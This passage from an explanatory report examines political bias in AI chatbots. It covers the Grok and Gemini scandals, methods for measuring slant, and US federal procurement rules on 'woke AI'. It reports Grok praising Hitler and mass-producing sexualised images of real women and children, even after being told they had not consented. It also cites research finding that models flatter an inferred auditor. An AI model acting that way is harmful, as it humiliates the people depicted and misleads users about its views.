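In Washington, the posts did xAI little lasting harm. On 14 July, six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google and Anthropic, having signed a similar one with OpenAI in June. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September to question the award to xAI, citing Grok's antisemitic posts among other concerns. The award shows that the Pentagon did not treat the posts as disqualifying, but it is poor evidence that the Pentagon was rewarding Musk's politics, since xAI's rivals received the same terms and such contracts take months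 to arrange. Wired reported in August that, after the posts, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for the rest of the government, had dropped a planned deal to offer Grok to federal agencies. The agency revived the deal and announced it in September.

### The sexualised images

The third episode did far more damage and had the least to do with political opinions. In December 2025 xAI let all X users generate and edit pictures with Grok. Users could ask Grok to undress someone in a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

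There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 posts and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million, or 41% of the total, were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that 65% were sexualised, or about three million in all.

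The second estimate produced the most quoted number in the affair, 23,000 sexualised images of children. Such images made up about 0.5% of the sample (101 images), and applying that rate to the 4.6 million images that Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports for the period gives roughly 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center also counted swimwear as revealing clothing, so its category is broader than the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the number a minimum and applies the legal label to all of it, which claims more than the sample can support. Even the lowest of these figures is appalling, and readers who distrust the Center still have the newspaper's separate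 count of images of women.

xAI blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the tool. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, blamed the company, saying that for xAI "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". His evidence includes Grok's system prompt, which told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. xAI had begun publishing its prompts after the "white genocide" episode, and the promise of transparency it made then had now given a prosecutor something to quote. Vergnolle adds a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

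On 8 January X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images, though Jones said it "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users (the statement is in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). After that, the account mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still supplied leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Musk invited users to try to break the new moderation. TechSpot reported that in Britain, where X said it was blocking such requests to comply with the law, reporters using free accounts could still undress real women in pictures. In October 2026,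 The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented.

These images are less closely linked to right-wing politics than the earlier episodes were. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a law firm's briefing, described an "anti-woke" novelty that turned into a global scandal. That connection is partly right, because a company that promotes its chatbot as answering what others refuse has a reason to keep refusals rare. But a company with no interest in politics could have made the same choice to win users. Jones accuses xAI of having that commercial motive, saying it stripped out safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of people.

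### Where the partisan pattern broke

The first American complaints came largely from Democrats. Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. More than 40 Democrats in the Texas House asked the state's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, to investigate (Hoodline's *Texas Democrats Urge Paxton To Investigate Grok AI* (2026)). The Democratic attorneys general of California and Arizona opened investigations.

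Some Republicans also objected. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had sponsored the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, called many of the posts unacceptable and said they violated it. Later in January, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter. According to Singer, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, the effort was led by the Democratic attorneys general of Connecticut and North Carolina and the Republican attorneys general of Utah and Pennsylvania. The Republican attorneys general of Idaho and Kansas also signed. The signatories acknowledged that other AI products had similar problems but thought Grok deserved special attention because it had made the images so easy to create and spread.

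According to the D.C. Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images Generated By Grok*, the letter called on xAI to make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete those already made, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. None of these practical steps required anyone to take a view on Musk's politics or on what counts as bias. A religious conservative and a feminist would both consider it wrong to undress a child in a photograph, even if they would give different reasons.

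Agreement on the harm did not extend to punishment. The two states that sued in November 2026, Virginia and Oregon, both have Democratic attorneys general. This is only weak evidence that party mattered, because Republican officials may have preferred to negotiate or to wait for the outcome of the first cases.

The executive branch was friendlier to Musk. On 12 January 2026, at the height of the scandal, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. That day the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which obliges platforms to protect users from illegal content (RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans.

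The European Union also began an investigation under its Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still open in early December 2026, and European regulators were under strong American pressure to enforce the Act less strictly. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department backed X's challenge to an earlier European fine of €120 million, the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months. That fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, not Grok. But a Republican who dislikes European rules on online speech now has a reason to oppose a penalty for images he finds repulsive.

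### Gemini and Grok side by side

| | Gemini, February 2024 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Grok, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | Hidden instructions added diversity to pictures of people | Someone put a political instruction in the system prompt | Instructions encouraged offence and matched users' tone | Weak limits on editing photographs |
| **Harm** | False history, and refusals to depict white people | A false racial claim in unrelated conversations | Antisemitism and praise for Hitler | Sexualised pictures of real people, including children |
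| **Company's response** | Paused the feature within weeks of launch; a named executive apologised | Blamed someone it did not name; published its prompts | Apologised through Grok's account; removed the code | Blamed "bad actors"; tightened limits in stages |
| **Political critics** | Republicans | Mostly critics of Musk | Democrats such as Warren; governments abroad | Democrats first, then officials of both parties |
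| **Official consequences** | Letters from Montana's attorney general and three senators | No inquiry comparable to those of 2026 | Polish complaint to the EU; partial block in Turkey; one federal deal delayed | Temporary bans, investigations on several continents, two state lawsuits |

Google's apology was more complete in one way, because an executive signed it and the chief executive told staff the results were unacceptable. In July 2025, xAI explained more about how its failure happened than Google ever did about its own. Neither company said publicly who had written or approved the instructions.

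Grok's failures had much heavier official consequences than Google's, but almost all of them followed the sexualised images. The July posts are a fairer comparison, and they brought Musk's company some foreign complaints and a temporary loss of federal business. A conservative who looks only at the totals might still conclude that regulators punish Musk and spare Google.

### Did each party judge like cases alike?

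Grok's May 2025 replies are the closest match for Gemini's pictures. Both involved race and came from a concealed instruction, and neither broke any obvious law. Someone who objects to hidden political steering as such should object to both, as DiResta did. She called for companies to publish their system prompts and disclose manual changes to a model's behaviour, whatever their political direction.

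The consumer protection argument that Montana's Republican attorney general made against Google would apply at least as well to a "truth-seeking" chatbot that somebody had ordered to give a set answer on South Africa. Likewise, Democrats who think a concealed instruction in Grok is an abuse of power should be uneasy about Google's, even if its purpose was to counter stereotypes. Virginia and Oregon later sued Musk's companies under consumer protection laws, so officials of both parties have used much the same legal theory against the company whose politics they distrust.

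People who deny that there was a double standard usually argue that Grok's failures were more severe. A picture of a Black founding father misinforms people and may insult them, but it does not humiliate an identifiable woman in front of her colleagues. This argument is strong for the images and justifies most of the difference in official action. It also has some force for the July posts, since praising Hitler is worse than depicting his soldiers as the wrong race. It is weaker for the May replies, which lasted a few hours and which Grok hedged.

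They also argue that the owners' intentions differed. Musk publicly complained about Grok's answers and announced that he was changing them, and the July posts followed within days. Nobody at Google had intended Gemini to produce images of Black Nazi soldiers. On this view, Gemini's failures came from a clumsy attempt at fairness, while Grok's came from a powerful man changing a source of information to fit his own opinions.

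A conservative can argue the reverse, since Google's diversity instructions reflected company policy and stayed in place until outsiders noticed, whereas xAI says the May change broke its rules. Neither Musk nor Google asked for the outputs that caused the outrage, "MechaHitler" and the soldiers, and both companies had to apologise for them. And if Musk has been trying to build a mouthpiece for the right, the responses of those surveyed who placed Grok on the left suggest that he has not succeeded.

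Musk's general intentions for Grok are clearer than his role in particular incidents. He openly wanted Grok to be less like the media, which makes him responsible for the direction of the July instructions even if he never saw the three lines. The dispute over the May replies is about who changed the prompt and whether Musk knew. xAI says it investigated thoroughly, so it may well know the answer, but it has not named anyone.

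## Are chatbots politically biased, and why?

The Gemini and Grok scandals each involved a limited set of strange answers. A chatbot has a political slant if its answers to ordinary questions measurably tend to favour one side of a political dispute. Most researchers who have tested this find that mainstream chatbots lean left on contested American issues. They disagree about how far, and the same chatbot can look heavily slanted on one test and nearly balanced on another.

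Researchers measure chatbots' political slant in four main ways. They give the chatbots political questionnaires, ask people to rate the chatbots' answers, make matching requests from opposite political sides, or compare the answers with facts and opinion polls.

### Political questionnaires

The simplest way to measure a chatbot's political bias is to give it a quiz written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two such quizzes in 2025. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and scores economic and social views separately. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times in fresh chats and used the most common answer. If a chatbot declined to choose, they told it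 up to five times to pick an option.

The mainstream chatbots' answers leaned left. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, scored at the far right of Pew's scale but changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions when asked again. Truth Search, from Trump's network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored as liberal on the Political Compass.

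Political quizzes are easy to run and repeat, and they score a chatbot's answers as left or right, but people rarely ask a chatbot to tick "strongly agree". In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised an early study that used such a quiz. According to Willison's summary in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, their main finding was that models were far more likely to give an unbiased answer to an open question than to a multiple-choice one.

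An overall score can also hide shifts in opposite directions. The New York Times put a survey's questions to successive versions of Grok in 2025. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had by 11 July moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion.

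Chatbots may also adapt to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models and argues that political bias tests pick up sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they seem to want to hear. If so, a quiz that seems to come from an academic might draw more liberal answers than a conservative user would get.

### What readers perceive

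Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked the public to judge whether chatbots are politically biased. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), from the Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs, reports that 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names, and made 180,126 evaluations in all.

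On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a left slant in the models of seven of the eight. Democrats had no partisan reason to agree with the complaint, so their agreement is good evidence that it is more than Republican grievance.

Respondents saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Respondents from both parties ranked Musk's xAI second to OpenAI for left-leaning answers, and Grok ranked first when the researchers repeated the exercise in late summer. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that respondents saw no slant in Gemini 2.5 on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant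 on three.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw this answer as left-leaning. They rated an answer from Google that set out strong arguments for both sides as neutral. A short instruction to be neutral made answers seem more balanced, particularly to Republicans. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in the later survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted.

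Ratings like these show what users notice, which matters for trust, but they cannot establish whether an answer is fair. Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct answer as biased and a false one as neutral. The ratings also reflect the views of the American public in 2025, and Canadians might consider the same answer about state healthcare middle of the road.

Different methods can produce conflicting rankings. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, used several methods to analyse text produced by chatbots and also found that most leaned left. But according to Fox News, its report in early 2025 ranked Grok a close second to Gemini for lack of bias. A few months later, Westwood and his colleagues' respondents rated xAI's models among the most slanted. Changes to Grok may explain part of the difference.

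### Paired prompts

The ChatGPT users who asked for poems about Trump and Biden had invented a crude paired-prompt test. Anthropic automated the idea in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. An example in eWeek's *Anthropic* asks a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that the law weakens it.

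A second model, the grader, compares both responses and judges whether the first is better (A), the second is better (B) or the two are similarly helpful (C). Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* counts a pair as even-handed if the grader gives C a probability above 0.5. The grader also rates each response from 1 to 5 for refusing the request and for hedging, which includes caveats and counterarguments. On each scale, a response's score is the combined probability of a 4 or 5, and Anthropic averages the two responses' scores in each pair.

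The scores below are invented to show how this works for the healthcare pair.

| | "Strengthens" | "Weakens" | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which response is better?** | A: 0.30 | B: 0.05 | C: 0.65, so even-handed |
| **Refusal** | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03, so no refusal |
| **Hedging** | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40, below the threshold |

The chatbot made the liberal case confidently and the conservative case with many caveats, but this pair still passes as even-handed because averaging the two hedging scores hides the difference. A conservative who suspected this kind of bias would need to see the scores separately.

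The headline figure is the percentage of pairs that pass. If 1,269 of the 1,350 pairs pass, the model scores 94%. The score would be the same whether the other 81 all favoured the left, all favoured the right or split evenly. The score also does not reflect small but consistent preferences. A model would score 100% even if the grader slightly preferred its liberal response in every pair, as long as C stayed above 0.5.

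In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. When Anthropic repeated the test on newer models for *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%. The comparison between companies is imperfect because in the 2025 test Claude had a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

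Anthropic also used Claude as the grader. As a check, it had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Since most pairs pass, two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.55. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. When one response in a pair only said that the issue was complicated, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair while Claude failed it.

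Hall objects to companies grading their own models. His research with Westwood and Grimmer found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from the public's. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Two grading models from different companies could agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, however, so a sceptic can rerun the test with human judges.

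OpenAI's test resembles the paired prompt. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote roughly 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five angles each. The immigration questions ranged from one about "racist border militarization" to one about the country being "invaded". GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

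The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias when answering neutral questions. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most conversations are about things like recipes and code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, disputed OpenAI's claim that the trouble lay mainly with charged questions. It said it had received biased answers to neutral questions about who was responsible for the Israel–Hamas peace deal and which party was more to blame for the 2025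 government shutdown. The shutdown question required a one-word answer, which rules out balance. The peace deal question is a fairer test, but one or two questions cannot show how common the problem is.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree with Brookings about whether refusing to answer political questions is a fault. Gemini refused to answer Brookings' quizzes, and the researchers treated this as a working safeguard. OpenAI counts an unjustified political refusal as a form of bias, and Anthropic marks models down for refusing.

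### Comparison with opinion polls and facts

Opinion polls offer a benchmark that no AI company controls. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built to compare models' answers with the public's. It measures how far a model's answers would have to move to match a group's.

Suppose a poll question has four answers, ranging from strong support for a policy to strong opposition. In that order, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of Democrats choose each answer, as do 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of Republicans. A chatbot always picks strong support. To match the Democrats, 30% of its answers would have to move one step, 15% two steps and 5% three steps, an average of 0.75 steps. Matching the Republicans would take an average of 2 steps. Dividing by the largest possible move, three steps, gives distances of 0.25 and 0.67, so the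 chatbot is much closer to the Democrats.

Comparing a chatbot's answers with Americans' opinions shows which way it leans and how far. But the public can be wrong about facts, and a majority has no special authority on moral questions, so a chatbot that disagrees with most Americans doesn't necessarily need correcting.

Checking answers against facts avoids that difficulty where the facts are clear. Researchers at Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That is a serious failure, but an error rate alone is not evidence of slant. To test for slant, the researchers would have to sort the errors by which party each one helped.

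### A retest in 2026

In June 2026 The Washington Post put the Westwood study's questions to newer models. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the same figure for the other models as 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

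OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. An independent replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, got figures similar to the Post's when it used the Post's instructions, but quite different figures without them.

| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **The Post's result** | 80% | 43% |
| **Word limit removed** | 62% | 17% |
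| **All of the Post's instructions removed** | 34% | 9% |
| **Fringe questions removed as well** | 16% | 0% |

The Post had also told the models to write at a 9th-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have made them more likely to argue for one side, though that effect was within the margin of error. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that the measured political stance of GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 also depended on how the researchers constructed the prompts.

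The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed fringe questions, such as whether the US should conquer new territory for its resources. The filter is reasonable, since rejecting conquest is weak evidence that a chatbot is left-wing, but it means the last row of the table covers fewer questions than the others.

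Some slant remained. An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, and on a stricter scoring, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions and 30% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. Most of GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers were moderate, and only 11% of the total were solidly left. Two AI models, one of them a newer Claude, did this scoring, with some checking by hand.

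The pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 finding that a chatbot leans left more when a test pushes it harder to choose. The Post's 80% is therefore a poor guide to long conversations, but it may be a better guide to quick ones, since many people want a two-sentence answer.

### Where the slant comes from

Chatbots' liberal lean may come partly from their training text. Brookings points to heavy use of Wikipedia and of Reddit, a discussion site whose users lean left. Shared text would explain why chatbots from rival companies in the US and China lean the same way. The Decoder suggests that Grok was trained on the same data as its competitors, or even on their chatbots' output. Fine-tuning also contributes, as comparisons of models before and after it show that it generally adds to the liberal lean.

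Human ratings could add to the slant if raters prefer answers that match their own politics. The replication of the Post's test extends Semafor's theory about the missing Trump poem, proposing that online racism often appears next to praise for Trump, so a model trained to avoid racism also tends to avoid ordinary conservative opinions. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for much of the slant.

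Developers often use the human ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. During fine-tuning, the reward model scores the chatbot's practice answers. The replication cites a 2024 experiment in which Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer truthful statements and found that the models still leaned modestly left. Some liberals will conclude that the facts support their views. A conservative can answer that somebody chose which statements to label as true, and that an unbalanced selection would produce the same lean.

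The evidence is strongest for system prompts, because testers can change one and ask the same questions again. Westwood and his colleagues reduced the slant people saw by adding an instruction to be neutral, and removing the Post's instructions cut GPT-5.5's one-sided answers by more than half. A prompt can therefore hide or expose a slant, but these results do not explain why the slant usually points left.

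Developers' politics probably matter too, mostly because developers fail to notice a slant they share. According to the replication, staff at the leading companies are more liberal than the country, so an answer most Americans would call left-leaning may look moderate to them. Other causes have little to do with anyone's politics. Companies sell the same model in the United States and in Britain, where state healthcare is uncontroversial among conservatives. Republican positions have also changed. Scepticism about tariffs was common in the party before Trump, but an answer that expresses it now sounds Democratic.

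The Manhattan Institute cites studies in which relatively cheap fine-tuning moved a model's politics left, right or to the centre, so conservatives can fairly say that a company that leaves the slant in place has chosen to. Gab's experience suggests that changing the slant is harder than those studies imply. It built Arya on "conservative principles", and Arya scored far right on Brookings' quizzes, but half its answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments. Musk has had similar trouble with Grok. One exception was transgender rights, where Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's. The Decoder infers that someone intervened on that topic, which is possible, but a single topic is weak evidence.

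### Does a model value some lives more than others?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) makes the more alarming claim that language models have coherent value systems and don't just repeat biases from their training text. The researchers gave models many choices between two outcomes and calculated which values best explained the choices. They found, among other things, that models valued lives in some countries more than in others.

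A simplified calculation shows how a model's choices become an exchange rate between lives. Suppose its choices imply that saving *N* people from a country has a value of *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how sensitive the choices are to the number of people and *b* how much they favour that country. If *a* is the same for two countries and their *b* values differ by *d*, then one life in the favoured country is worth *e*^(*d*/*a*) lives in the other. With *d* = 0.5, that is about 1.6 lives if *a* = 1 and about 12 if *a* = 0.2. A shocking exchange rate can therefore reflect a strong preference for one nationality, or a slight preference combined with low sensitivity to the number of people saved.

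The finding gives conservatives a stronger argument than a lopsided poem does, because someone who believes that every life counts equally can object to a ranking by nationality without defending any Republican policy. The objection also becomes more pressing as companies and governments let AI agents, which act as well as answer questions, make decisions about people.

The weakness is the forced choice. A model that must save either a German or a Pakistani cannot reply that their lives are equal, so any small habit will look like a preference. It might tend to pick the option listed first, or link poorer countries with greater need. Swapping the order can cancel out the first habit but not the second. If the model would call the two lives equal when allowed to, its "exchange rate" describes how it breaks ties. That is still worth knowing about a system that might one day have to choose who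 gets scarce medicine, but it is weak evidence that the model would sacrifice ten people of one nationality for one of another when it had other options.

### Neutrality when the parties dispute the facts

On questions of value, a workable definition of neutrality is that a chatbot describes each side's view in terms that side would accept, gives both the same quality of help, and keeps its own verdict out of the answer. Paired prompts test roughly this. Some scholars object that no position is neutral, since a middle course tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is "only one of the values" people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. A company can accept both points and still treat users on both sides alike.

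The definition doesn't work when the parties disagree about what is true, because a balanced answer then presents a false claim as a respectable opinion, while an accurate one sides with one party. Hall wants models to present both sides where the evidence is mixed or values conflict, and to state a conclusion where the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that deciding which questions belong in which group is enormously difficult, and he wants companies to publish how they do it.

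Letting the public decide which questions are disputed doesn't solve the problem. Under a rule like the replication's 30% threshold, a question counts as disputed once enough people in each party take opposite sides. That works for the death penalty, but on vaccine safety it would let a party make a settled question count as disputed by persuading a third of its supporters of something false. Chatbots would then have to give the falsehood equal time.

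Consistency is easier to check than neutrality. Testers could pair factual claims that are awkward for different camps, such as the human causes of climate change for many conservatives and the safety of genetically modified food for some on the left, and check whether the evidence has to be equally strong before a chatbot states each one plainly. A company whose chatbot passed would still anger people whose claims fell short of the standard, but they could no longer say it held them to a different one.

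## What did the US government do about "woke AI"?

President Trump responded to complaints about biased chatbots by signing an executive order on 23 July 2025 that limits which language models federal agencies may buy. The order binds those agencies but is not a law passed by Congress. At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The order is narrower than his speech because it does not regulate chatbots sold to the public.

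### The executive order

Trump calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI" in the opening findings of *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). His definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, which would be a fault in any chatbot. It also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars debate and a chatbot has to be able to explain.

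The findings cite three incidents without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three match complaints made about Google's Gemini in early 2024. Trump blames the pictures on a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements", but the evidence points to hidden instructions that rewrote users' requests. The difference matters for the remedy because a company can disclose an instruction much more easily than it can explain the effects of training.

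The list omits Grok, which had praised Hitler two weeks earlier and had brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May. All the listed examples had offended conservatives, but the rules that follow would also cover Grok.

Agencies may buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

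That last exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. Suppose a company's system prompt tells a chatbot to describe every tax cut as a gift to the rich. The company breaks the rule if it hides the prompt, but has a good argument that it complies if it shows the prompt to users. If the chatbot instead picked up the habit from its training text, nobody built it in intentionally, though an agency could still object that the chatbot isn't a neutral tool. Trump also told the White House budget office to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results.

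The order binds civilian and military departments, independent agencies and corporations the government wholly owns, but allows exceptions for national security systems. It affects companies only through their government contracts. The text concerns the model an agency is buying, so a company could sell the government a neutral version and offer the public a different one. Michigan Public described the order more broadly, as a ban on contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias.

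Each new contract must require the model to follow the principles. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The order doesn't give anyone the right to sue the government to enforce it, even a citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot.

### The budget office's guidance

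Trump gave the budget office 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the order. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI".

Vought told agencies to request four things whenever they buy a language model:

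- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system around it or its data, of the kind developers often publish
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Major developers already publish most of this. If an agency wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, it may also ask for system prompts, details of what the filters block, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. It may also ask whether the company changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

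Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) treated the OMB guidance as a set of disclosure rules. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias. That overstates the guidance, since bias tests are among the optional requests.

The optional list also includes the system prompt and other instructions around the model. Agencies don't have to request these, though they are the item most relevant to the order's own examples. A published summary of Gemini would probably not have revealed the instruction to diversify pictures, and a user guide to Grok would not have mentioned South Africa. To catch either problem, an agency would have needed the system prompt or the other instructions.

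In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that evaluates itself can choose the test on which its model does best. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them.

Vought set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for agencies to update their purchasing policies. His guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

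### From principles to contracts

Some contract writers went further than the guidance. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, supplies a clause for the department's contracts that says a chatbot's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and correct any systematic bias at its own expense. If it doesn't fix a serious breach within a set period, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

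This clause is stricter than the order because it covers unintended slant and doesn't let a contractor comply simply by disclosing a judgement. It also creates a conflict between the principles. A truthful chatbot must say no when asked whether Trump won the 2020 election, which disadvantages a viewpoint that many Republicans hold. The clause doesn't state which principle takes priority. The department would presumably accept the truthful answer, but the contractor has to trust it to do so. The clause does not cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

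The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote three versions of its requirements for AI systems. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), named DEI as an example of dogma and let officials test a model at any time with questions they did not have to reveal. It also barred systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A similar demand led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

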